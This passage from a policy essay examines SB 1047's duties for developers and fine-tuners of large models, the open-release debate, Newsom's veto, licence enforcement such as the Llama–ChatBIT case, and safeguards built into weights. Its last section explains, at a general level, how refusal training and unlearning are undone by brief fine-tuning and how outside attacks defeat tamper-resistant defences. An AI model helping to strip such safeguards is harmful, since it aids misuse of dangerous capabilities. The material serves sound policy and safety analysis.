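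If somebody then uses B's version in an attack that does $600 million of damage to the grid, A is not automatically liable, because the Attorney General has to show that A violated the bill and that the violation caused the harm. A developer that tested carefully and found nothing alarming may owe nothing, but one that skipped the fine-tuning tests could face a first penalty of up to $20 million, along with damages. This case matters most for misuse because safety training can be undone for far less than the $10 million threshold. The experiment that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's cost less than $0.20.

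Spending $20 million, twice the dollar threshold, does not make B a developer either, because B has used too few operations. Short summaries of the bill tend to leave this out. Cheaper computing would change the result. At 25 cents per 10¹⁸ operations, the same $20 million would buy 8×10²⁵ operations, and B would have a developer's duties.

At $40 million, B is a developer. Before fine-tuning, it needs its own security, shutdown capability and protocol, and it must assess the result before using or releasing it. B's duties cover the whole model it releases, including any danger already in A's weights. If B publishes that model, it also has to consider cheap fine-tunes by others.

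B's new duties do not clearly end A's responsibility. According to thezvi, a fine-tune this large belongs to the fine-tuner, which is the natural reading of the thresholds. But the bill has no clause releasing A, and A's original model might still have materially enabled a later harm. A court would probably have to decide whether the dangerous ability came from A's training or B's.

The thresholds work less well when several people build on one another's versions. If B spends $20 million and publishes the result, and company C spends another $20 million on it, together they have used 4×10²⁵ operations, but neither has reached the threshold alone. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop people from splitting up a project to avoid the rules. Those principles would not help if B and C had never heard of each other, which is common among people who share open-weight models. A would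 then be the only developer in the chain, and the final model could be very different from anything A had tested.

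## The argument over SB 1047 and open release

Company A's position in that example, with duties that extend to versions strangers have made, led many people to believe that SB 1047 would end the open release of large models. Their argument can be put like this:

1. Before releasing a covered model, a developer must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, including harm from other people's modified versions.
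2. Nobody knows a reliable way to stop people from modifying weights they have downloaded.
3. So no careful developer could release the weights of a covered model.

The argument that SB 1047 was an unannounced ban on large open-weight models is unsound as stated, but a narrower version is sound, and the bill's supporters mostly accepted it.

### What reasonable care would have demanded

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) came close to this argument in a letter to Wiener on 8 August. They wrote that the maker of a word processor can't give an assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note, and that developers of open models are in the same position. At the time, the bill still required "reasonable assurance" about derivatives. It defined this as less than certainty but didn't specify how much less, so their complaint was fair.

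A week later Wiener's amendments replaced assurance with reasonable care. As thezvi explained, reasonable care requires weighing the burden of a precaution against its benefit, but does not require proof that a product is safe. A developer would not have been negligent merely for failing to do something impossible, such as controlling a stranger's copy of its model.

That reply leaves out the bill's separate ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Suppose a developer trains a model with the best safeguards available, then finds that it would guide a novice through making a pathogen once someone removes those safeguards. The only remaining precaution would be to keep the weights private, and the bill would almost certainly have required that, so the critics were right about models of this kind.

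They were wrong about covered models in general, because modifying a model is not in itself a critical harm. Testers can remove the model's refusals and see what it can do. If it gives little help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure, the developer can publish it, even if it is easy to modify. But a careful developer could not publish a covered model that would be too dangerous without its safeguards.

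Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, was content with that. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models far more advanced than those of the time. thezvi advised any developer that could not find reasonable safeguards to stop until it had some.

Wiener made the rule sound easier to comply with than it was. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (May 2024), he told developers that if their tests showed no extremely hazardous capabilities, they were "in the clear". But a court could have found the tests careless, and the original developer can't try every expensive modification that others might make. The critics' argument is strongest for models with ambiguous test results, where a cautious lawyer would advise against release even though an engineer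 might see no real danger.

### Severe harms and existing law

Supporters also replied that the bill covered very few harms. A ransom note is far from a critical harm, so the word-processor comparison fit poorly. In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) objected that developers cannot predict every use of a model. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, answered that they did not have to, since the bill concerned only specific, serious harms. His answer is less reassuring about hacking, because finding flaws in a company's own software takes the same skill as finding them in a power grid's.

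The bill also excluded harm caused by information that people could readily find elsewhere. Wiener contrasted instructions for a bomb, which a search engine can supply, with help in designing a new biological weapon and planning its use. Because the exclusion covered only information, it would have protected developers of models that repeat textbooks but not a developer whose model carried out an attack by itself.

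The supporters' most ambitious reply was that developers already had a duty of care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited a section of the state's Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care". In July, Wiener relied on the same principle in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), addressed to a start-up accelerator and a venture capital firm. He wrote that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047.

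If he was right, developers already owed reasonable care and already could not control downloaded copies. The argument against the bill would then also imply that no careful developer could have released an open-weight model before 2024, though Meta, among others, had released several.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, replied that software contracts often prevent users from suing over purely financial losses. This argument has little bearing on the harms covered by the bill, since people injured in a blackout have usually signed no contract with the developer of the model that caused it. The firm made a better point about duties that apply before anyone is hurt, since negligence law does not require a published protocol or a yearly audit.

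Wiener had also described this area of law as "new and unsettled". A general duty that courts have rarely applied to AI developers deters them less than a statute written for them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have left existing duties in force and added its own, increasing developers' legal exposure. Anthropic (2024) offered a more candid defence of the bill than the claim that little would change. It counted the added exposure among the bill's benefits, because tying liability to the quality of a safety protocol gives companies a reason to write a good one.

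### Supporters and opponents

Wiener said he wanted to protect open release in the vast majority of cases. He had turned down proposals for automatic liability, state licences and lawsuits by members of the public. Bengio called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think openness was always good. He wanted acceptable risk to be decided democratically rather than by the most reckless company. Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's essay. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on deep learning, also backed the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

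Anthropic moved from conditional to cautious support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, it offered in July to back the bill if Wiener limited penalties to actual harm or imminent risk, abolished the planned Frontier Model Division, and removed the perjury provisions and the identity checks on cloud customers. Wiener kept the identity checks but accepted the other changes. On 21 August the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

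Amodei added that Anthropic was not certain of this. He worried that the state could still go to court before any harm had occurred, and that binding rules for auditors might bring back the prescriptive regulation he had opposed. He did not discuss open weights. The duties that troubled Meta most, which concerned copies of a model held by other people, hardly affected Anthropic because its models were hosted.

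Meta objected to those duties. In June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google and OpenAI also opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun did too. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance conceded that the bill did not single out open source but argued that it would still severely penalise responsible open developers.

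Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi separately called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024). Two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote again four days later about the amended version. They welcomed its public reporting and whistleblower protections but still opposed it, because they thought the science of testing AI models was too undeveloped for such a law. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, that members of a gridlocked Congress were obstructing a state that was trying to act.

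### What the bill said

Some of the dispute was about the text itself and could have been settled by reading it, although the text kept changing.

| Claim | Who made it | What the text said |
|---|---|---|
| Developers need a kill switch for downloaded copies | Li, Andreessen Horowitz | Arguable before August; wrong about the final text |
| Anyone who modifies a covered model is subject to the law | Andreessen Horowitz | Only developers had these duties, and cheap fine-tuning did not make someone a developer |
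| Developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse | Y Combinator | Perjury required a deliberate lie, and the August amendments removed it |
| Companies outside California are exempt | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz | The definition of a developer did not mention location |

Li feared that programmers would stop building on open models if somebody could delete the programs they had downloaded. Five weeks earlier, Wiener had said the shutdown duty did not cover models outside the developer's control. But Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the July text applied the word "controlled" only to derivatives, not to the covered model. Wiener's reading was the better one if that text already counted unmodified copies as derivatives, as the final bill did. Still, the firm had found a real ambiguity, which Wiener fixed.

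Opponents kept making other claims after amendments had addressed them. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), dated 6 September, still accused the bill of demanding "unrealistic guarantees" and imposing liability "regardless of culpability". By then the bill required reasonable care, and a developer that had complied would not have been liable under it.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups, pointing to some that had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold measured spending on computing power for a single model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it that way.

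### Whether developers would have stopped

Reading the bill correctly was not enough to predict what companies would do. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that opponents' ultimate fear was that Meta would close its models to reduce its liability, leaving small companies with nothing to build on. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported the same worry among critics when Wiener spoke at Y Combinator.

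The prediction depends partly on how likely a developer thinks it is to be held liable for a disaster, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the computing power for a model cost $200 million, and its developer sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to pay for a $1 billion disaster because it broke the law. Its expected damages are $1 million, and the maximum first penalty of $20 million adds only $20,000. If the chance is 1 in 20, the total rises to $51 million. Only a developer that thought its model quite dangerous, or its own testing poor, would have had much to fear, and a safety law should deter such developers. But a company that gives its weights away may earn little from doing so, and then even a small legal cost could lead it to withhold them.

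Both sides cited precedents. Wiener recalled that companies had threatened to leave California over its privacy law but had stayed. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union because of its rules. The European example is closer to the question of open release because it concerns whether to release a product, not where to put a headquarters. But a company can withhold a hosted product from one region, whereas people in California can download published weights no matter where someone uploads them.

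Lofgren and Eshoo used that fact to argue that the bill would push developers towards closed models without keeping out weights published in another state. Wiener had said in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent to Lofgren before the amendments, that the bill would cover any developer doing business in California. That would have included Meta, but not a foreign laboratory with no business there. This objection has held up, since most of the strongest open-weight models came from China by late 2026.

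China took the lead in open weights even though SB 1047 never became law, which makes the prediction about American developers hard to judge. If the bill had passed, a similar shift would have been little evidence of its effect.

### Regulating the model or its use

Some opponents would have rejected the bill however carefully Wiener drafted it. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, published a letter in which a coalition acknowledged the amendments but said they did not fix the fundamental problem, that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Andreessen Horowitz noted that federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. On this view, a model is a general-purpose tool, and the law should punish the person who misuses it.

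Holding only the person who chose to do harm responsible leaves developers free to publish open-weight models and does not require anyone to predict what a model will enable. This may well be enough for fraud or harassment, where the police can often find the offender and the victim can recover.

The case for relying on criminal penalties against people who misuse models is much weaker for the harms in SB 1047. Someone planning mass murder is unlikely to be deterred by one more criminal charge, and prosecuting them afterwards can't undo a pandemic. That leaves the developer's decision to publish as the last dependable chance to prevent such a use.

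Bengio supported this point with the example of an open image model that people were using on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse material, in violation of its terms of use. But SB 1047 would not have covered that case, because it did not involve a "critical harm" as the bill defined it.

Lofgren and Eshoo instead proposed preventing biological and chemical attacks through federal rules on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. These controls would work against misuse of both open and hosted models, and are a good idea with or without a law on models. However, these controls would not help against cyberattacks, because an attacker needs only a computer.

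SB 1047 would have regulated developers, but only to prevent a short list of catastrophic uses, and it would have left ordinary uses of the same models alone. The remaining disagreement is over whether a company should have to consider what criminals may do with its product. Some sellers of dangerous goods already have a legal duty to do so, but people who publish information rarely do, and model weights resemble both dangerous goods and published information.

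### Newsom's veto

On 17 September, at a conference in San Francisco, Newsom said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on AI development. California dominated the industry, he added, and he did not want to lose that, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). The veto message twelve days later took a different line. Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons:

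- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so.
- It ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system.
- It was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

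Newsom's veto message did not mention open source, open weights, derivatives, the shutdown duty or the critics' complaint that the bill made developers answer for other people's modifications. His reasons overlapped with secondary points in the critics' letters, where Li had called the size threshold arbitrary and Lofgren had asked for better evidence. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

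A law that met Newsom's objection about size would have worried open-source developers more, because extending the duties to small but dangerous models would have covered many of the companies and researchers whom the $100 million threshold protected. Kimi K3, the open model that most alarmed officials in July 2026, was a very large general-purpose model, which counts somewhat against Newsom's prediction. But distillation supports his view that training cost is an imperfect guide to danger.

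The objection about high-risk settings makes sense for a system that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, but it applies poorly to misuse, because someone seeking help with a weapon can use an ordinary chatbot. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot know in advance where people will use it, so a law based on the setting would place most of its duties on people other than the developer.

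The demand for evidence was the most reasonable of the three in 2024, when no public model had shown the dangerous abilities the bill described. But it was hard to know how much evidence to wait for. Anthropic had predicted in its August letter that serious misuse could become possible in perhaps one to three years. About two years later, GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that the prediction was right about hacking ability, though they are not evidence of the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent.

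### After the veto

Both sides read more into the veto than Newsom had written. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, in Andrew Ng's newsletter, thanked LeCun and Hugging Face's Clem Delangue for helping defeat the bill and praised Newsom's insistence on evidence. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Newsom announced that he would work with Li and other experts, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

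Mozilla did not think the amendments had solved the problem. Its representative told Roll Call that the bill would probably have shut out those building on open source, from Meta to academics and non-profit groups. Mozilla's claim overstates the effect on people who build on someone else's model. Most of them would have had no duties under the bill, though they would have suffered if Meta had stopped publishing its models.

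In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that the matter belonged to the federal government. Americans for Responsible Innovation then asked the bill's congressional opponents to pass the parts of it they had praised, starting with whistleblower protections, as MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

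Wiener's next bill, SB 53, avoided the dispute over kill switches. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended it so that developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but would not need that ability.

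## Licence terms and acceptable-use policies

Developers can forbid misuse without waiting for a law. Hosted models usually come with an acceptable-use policy, a list of uses that customers promise to avoid, and some developers attach a similar list to the licence for downloadable weights. A hosted provider can enforce its policy by closing an account, but a developer that has published its weights has to learn of the breach, find whoever committed it and persuade a court to act.

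### One promise in two settings

Suppose a customer of a hosted service has promised not to write malware and then asks the model for some. If the provider notices the request, it can close the account that day for breaching the terms, without going to court.

Moonshot's own service relies on such accounts and records. In Kimi's terms of service, Moonshot asks users to report any illegal use of an account. When a customer cancels, Moonshot keeps the registration data and activity records that the law requires and reserves the right to act on earlier breaches. If the same customer ran a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, Moonshot would learn of a breach only from someone else.

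### What the licences say

The MIT and Apache licences, which programmers have used for decades, are permissive. They let anyone use, change and sell the software for any purpose, as long as certain notices stay with it. A person who fine-tunes an MIT-licensed model for fraud may be committing a crime but isn't breaking the licence.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) allow copying and modification but forbid a list of uses. Stable Diffusion, an image model from 2022, is a well-known example of a model released under one. McDuff and colleagues counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences by the end of 2023. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, the successor to LLaMA, and put the forbidden uses in a separate policy. For Kimi K3, Moonshot added commercial conditions to the MIT licence. The table compares the main clauses of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement*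 (2024), Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and the Kimi K3 licence of July 2026.

| Clause | MIT and Apache 2.0 | RAIL (Stable Diffusion) | Llama | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | A list that includes breaking the law, exploiting minors and giving medical advice | A longer list that includes weapons, military uses, espionage and malware | None, but use must comply with applicable law |
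| Passing terms on | Keep the notices | Put the same restrictions in any agreement covering the model or a derivative | Supply a copy of the licence | Keep the notices |
| Commercial limits | None | None | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release need Meta's permission | Larger hosting businesses need a separate agreement; very large products must display the model's name |
| After a breach | No duty to delete | Developer may restrict use "remotely or otherwise" | Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model | No termination clause |
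| Liability | Developer disclaims it | Developer disclaims it | Meta limits its own, and the user covers claims against Meta arising from the user's conduct | Developer disclaims it |

RAIL goes furthest in trying to apply its terms to later versions of a model. Its definition of a derivative even includes a new model trained on the original's output. However, the developer cannot use RAIL's remote restriction clause on private copies of Stable Diffusion, because nothing in the weights gives the developer access to them.

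Llama's list of prohibited uses is broad enough to hinder legitimate users. It forbids using the model to operate critical infrastructure, which could rule out a power company. It also forbids creating malicious code, with no stated exception for people who test a client's defences. This ban would not stop a ransomware gang, but it might lead a cautious security firm to choose another model.

The commercial clauses are much more exact than the safety clauses. The Llama 2 licence set a limit of 700 million users, noted by Fortune (2023), but counted users only in the month before release. A company that passed the limit a year later was unaffected, so the clause could only have been aimed at firms that were already that large. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also barred people from using the models to improve rival language models, a term that appears in the comparison *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License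 Terms* (2024). By Llama 3.2, Meta allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama".

Moonshot has also tightened its commercial terms, but not its restrictions on misuse. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only one requirement to the MIT licence, that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name, according to the text kept by ScanCode LicenseDB. K3's licence kept that requirement and added the rule for hosting businesses, which applies once a company and its affiliates take in over $20 million in any twelve months. K3.1 Pro has its own licence, listed on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

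Meta, by contrast, released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports. This licence does not ban military use, although Meta is the company with the best-known ban on it. The Chinese developer MiniMax has used a licence that incorporates a list of prohibited uses, much as Llama's does.

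### What enforcement needs

To stop a forbidden use through the courts, a developer needs all of the following:

- a legal right in the weights, from copyright or from a contract;
- knowledge of the breach;
- a defendant whom it can identify and a court can reach;
- a remedy that ends the use.

Copyright would be a stronger basis for enforcing licence terms than contract because it binds even people who never agreed to them. But American copyright protects what human authors create, and an automatic training process produces the weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that weights are largely not copyrightable, so there may be nothing to license. The code that comes with a model is more likely to be protected, but people can run the weights with other software.

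A contract binds only those who accept it. Under Meta's licence, people accept the terms by clicking a button or by using or distributing any part of the model. The licence should bind a company whose engineer clicked the button, but someone who got a fine-tuned copy over BitTorrent, without the licence attached, can plausibly deny having agreed to anything.

Licensors discover breaches largely by luck. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations of its policy, but this helps only if a witness knows that the model was Llama and reports it. Users may not know which model even a popular commercial product is built on. It emerged in 2026 that Composer 2, from the coding company Cursor, was built on Kimi K2.5, and Recording Law describes the licensing controversy that followed. Composer 2 was sold to programmers, who are better placed than most people to notice a product's underlying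 model, whereas a criminal's private tool would get far less scrutiny.

A licence is easiest to enforce against a company with assets in the country where the court sits. Meta's licence gives California's courts exclusive jurisdiction, which is convenient for suing a firm in San Francisco, but a foreign government or an anonymous gang can ignore a Californian judgment.

Even a developer that wins a claim under its licence may gain little. Meta can require a former licensee to delete Llama, but it can't easily check that every copy is gone, and the person can download another from someone else. Meta would also struggle to show that it lost money when a stranger used Llama to write malware, because it gave the model away. The victims who did lose money are not parties to the licence.

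Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts but had never gone to court to seek money or an order enforcing such terms. The terms may still be enforceable, since developers may have other reasons not to sue their users, but anyone who relies on the terms is relying on a remedy that has not been shown to work.

### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known test of these terms came on 1 November 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama. They had fine-tuned the model to gather and process intelligence and answer questions on military subjects. Six researchers from three institutions had described the tool in a paper that June. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research body.

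Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy. It also played down the importance of a single outdated model, given how much China was spending on AI. Three days after the report, Meta announced that it would let American government agencies and contractors use Llama for defence and national security.

Two of the conditions for enforcement were at least partly met. Meta knew of the breach and could identify those responsible, but only because they had put their names on a paper. Meta's legal right was uncertain, and nobody could have made the researchers delete the model even if a Californian judge had ordered it.

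The policy probably had more effect on the Pentagon's contractors. They had lawyers, and they had government contracts to protect, so a ban on military use was an obstacle for them until Meta lifted it. For some months, the ban therefore restrained only the military users Meta was willing to serve. Özcan and colleagues cite the affair, which they call alleged, as evidence that licences are often hard to enforce and that governments should worry more about access to the weights than about the wording of the licence.

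The affair provides much less evidence of harm. ChatBIT was a research project, and there was no public evidence that the army had used it. Reuters reported that the researchers had trained it on about 100,000 military dialogue records, a small number for a language model. At only 13 billion parameters, the model was also far from the best available in 2024.

### Whether terms reach derivatives

A use restriction can guide later users only if they can see it. Two large studies from 2025 suggest that restrictions often do not reach those users.

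Jewitt and colleagues, in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences through 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive terms by choosing a permissive licence. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that fine-tuned versions tended to have more permissive licences than the original models, often in violation of the original terms.

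These studies measured only how people label models, not how they use them. A hobbyist who marks a fine-tuned Llama as "MIT" may never use it for anything Meta forbids, while a fraudster may leave every notice in place. Much of the mislabelling is probably carelessness, since uploading a model takes less time than reading its licence. But the next person to download the model sees "MIT" and reasonably concludes that there are no restrictions, so even people who would have obeyed the terms never learn of them.

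Researchers can scan a million licence files automatically, but they can't see how people use private copies of a model, so it is much harder to measure how often people obey the use restrictions.

### What terms achieve

Licence terms work best on companies that have something to lose. *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley's advice to businesses, calls the licence the threshold issue and tells clients to confirm that it permits their intended use before they deploy a model. A bank that reads such advice won't use a model for something its licence forbids. This prevents some questionable uses by legitimate firms, such as automated loan decisions, but these firms were never likely to commit serious misuse such as attacking a power grid.

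Moonshot's hosting clause suggests that a licence term can be effective when the companies it covers are easy to identify. Interconnected, a newsletter, called the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison (2026) found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price. Matching prices don't prove that the providers had signed agreements, but a company that advertises K3 to the public would be foolish to do so without one, because Moonshot can find it by looking at its website.

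A hosting clause of this kind could do more for safety than a long list of forbidden uses. Moonshot could refuse to sign an agreement with a host unless the host filters requests, keeps logs and bans abusive customers. This would restore, at the largest hosts, most of the controls Moonshot gives up by publishing the weights. However, the public licence does not require these measures, and it exempts internal use and smaller hosts. An attacker could also run a private copy.

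Licence terms also allocate liability. Cooley warns that a company running its own copy of a model may have no promise from the developer to cover claims over harmful output, and becomes responsible for security and monitoring. Llama's licence goes further by making the user cover claims that others bring against Meta because of the user's conduct. This can encourage a solvent business to take care, but a promise of repayment from an anonymous attacker is worthless. The licence also can't remove any right a hospital may have to sue the developer after an attack, because the hospital never agreed to the terms.

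Hosts set their own terms, which apply whether or not anyone holds copyright in the weights. Databricks, a cloud company, forbids its customers to use Kimi models to build competing AI systems, although the K3 licence has no such restriction. A customer who breaks the rule risks losing the service. Sites that distribute weights can also delete a model or restrict who may download it, and a clear breach of the model's licence is an easily defended reason for doing so.

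Models removed from one site often reappear on another. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people. Two months later, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them. The ban presumably reduced casual use for a while, as takedowns of the leaked LLaMA did. Its effect would have lasted longer if the large sites had acted together.

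### The conflict with openness

A list of forbidden uses, however reasonable, prevents a licence from counting as open source. The Open Source Initiative's long-standing definition rules out discrimination against any person, group or field of endeavour, so a licence cannot meet it while banning commercial use or even the building of biological weapons.

The rule against restricting uses has a practical basis. Programmers combine software from hundreds of sources, and if each author added a personal list of forbidden uses, nobody could be sure which uses of the combined software were allowed. People also disagree about which uses are wrong. Meta banned military use and later made an exception for one country's agencies, which shows how quickly such a list can become political. Defenders of open source generally leave banning weapons to criminal law, which applies regardless of the licence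 terms.

Llama fails the definition in several ways. Besides the forbidden uses and the 700 million limit, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies individuals and companies based in the European Union rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. K3 fails because of its commercial terms. When Moonshot introduced the display requirement in 2025, Maffulli (2025) raised it on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?* "Badgeware" is programmers' term for software that must show its maker's brand. Willison credited Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

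Developers have commercial reasons to drop licence restrictions. Muse Glimmer was an attempt to win programmers back from Chinese rivals, according to the article summarised by Saini (2026) in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, praised its licence for having no commercial restrictions but said the model was not fully open source.

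Under the EU AI Act, a developer can also lose the exemption for open-source models if its licence restricts use. A developer that deletes its ban on weapons may therefore have fewer legal duties. That is an odd incentive for a safety law to create, although the loss to safety is small if the ban was not stopping anyone who wanted a weapon. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, argues that the Act encourages developers to make "openish" systems because it does not define open-source ones precisely.

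### Licence terms as a legal safeguard

A legislature could require developers to publish an acceptable-use policy, or let them list one as a safeguard in their safety protocols. The requirement would cost almost nothing, and honest users would at least learn what the developer considers dangerous. A clear ban might also help a prosecutor show that an offender knew the use was wrong.

A law should give developers very little credit for an acceptable-use policy as a safeguard against critical harms. People planning such harms already risk criminal penalties, and the threat of a civil claim by a company in another country adds almost no further deterrent. If a paragraph in a licence counted as a safeguard against cyberattacks, a developer could choose it because it is cheap, publish a model without testing it after fine-tuning, and still claim to have taken precautions.

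Legislation could fix some of these weaknesses. A legislature could ban a dangerous use directly, so that enforcement would not depend on copyright in the weights, and let a public prosecutor act in place of a developer that has little reason to sue. California did something similar for image labels by requiring developers to report uncooperative licensees to the Attorney General. But a prosecutor would have as much trouble as Meta finding an anonymous user abroad.

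Licence terms are more useful when they bind a known company that can act on them. An agreement that requires every large host of a model to log requests and ban abusers is a real precaution, provided the developer checks that the hosts comply. A sensible law would require a developer that relies on its licence to explain how it would learn of a breach, whom it could act against and how it would stop the use. Moonshot could explain this well for a cloud company that resells K3, but neither Moonshot nor Meta could do so for a stranger with a private copy. The only safeguards that still restrict that person are those in the weights.

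## Safeguards built into the model's weights

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or it can try to keep the model from learning the knowledge needed to answer them. Someone with their own copy of the model can easily undo the refusals by retraining it. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, but a developer can leave out only knowledge it can separate from the rest of what the model learns, and nobody has yet shown how to do that for hacking.

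Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by the number of training steps needed to undo a safeguard. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and the training software adjusts the weights once. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 16 unsolved problems, anyone can undo any safeguard with enough steps and data, and developers can only hope to make harmful retraining onerous enough. Even that is difficult, because one person can retrain the model and upload the result for everyone else.

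### Refusal training

A developer teaches a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, until it also declines similar requests it has not seen. This changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge almost untouched. A model that won't discuss how to make a virus more infectious still has whatever it learned about the subject from its training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

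People routinely remove the refusals trained into open-weight models. Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models altered in this way, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. A would-be attacker can therefore find one by searching the site, without knowing how to retrain a model.

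Refusals are still worth having. They work for people who use the model as shipped, including most customers of companies that host it, and they require little of the developer. But they are weak evidence that a model is safe to publish.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model. The developer trains the model further so that it gets worse at a chosen subject but stays as good as before at everything else. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, changes the numbers that pass between the model's layers. The developer trains small additions to the network so that harmful text produces a pattern of numbers unrelated to the original one, while harmless text produces the same pattern as before. The model's output then becomes incoherent when the dangerous subject comes up.

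Knowledge suppressed by unlearning tends to come back quickly. Casper and colleagues found that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning consistently undid the leading methods. A person who had really forgotten virology could not relearn it from a few pages, so fast recovery suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it.

Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare a model to withstand harmful retraining. In one common approach, the developer simulates such an attack while training the model, checks how well it worked, and adjusts the weights to make the next attack less effective. Papers introducing these methods often report that a model withstood retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples.

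Defences do much worse when tested by researchers who did not build them. Casper and colleagues found that the best methods lasted only several hundred steps in such tests. This is probably partly because developers train a defence against the attacks they thought of, while an outsider can change the data, the settings or the kind of attack. Methods that last longer also tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method, TAR, out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted attacks poorly and damaged the model.

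### Filtering the training data

Knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model, so a developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start. The developer does this by removing dangerous documents from the enormous body of text used in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns most of what it knows.

Deep Ignorance is the most thorough public test of this idea on open-weight models. Researchers from AISI, Oxford and the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same design and each was trained on 550 billion tokens, but for some of them the researchers first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

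The researchers built the filter in two stages:

1. Software searched every document for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 papers on the dangerous topics. About 91% of documents had too few of these terms to need a second look.
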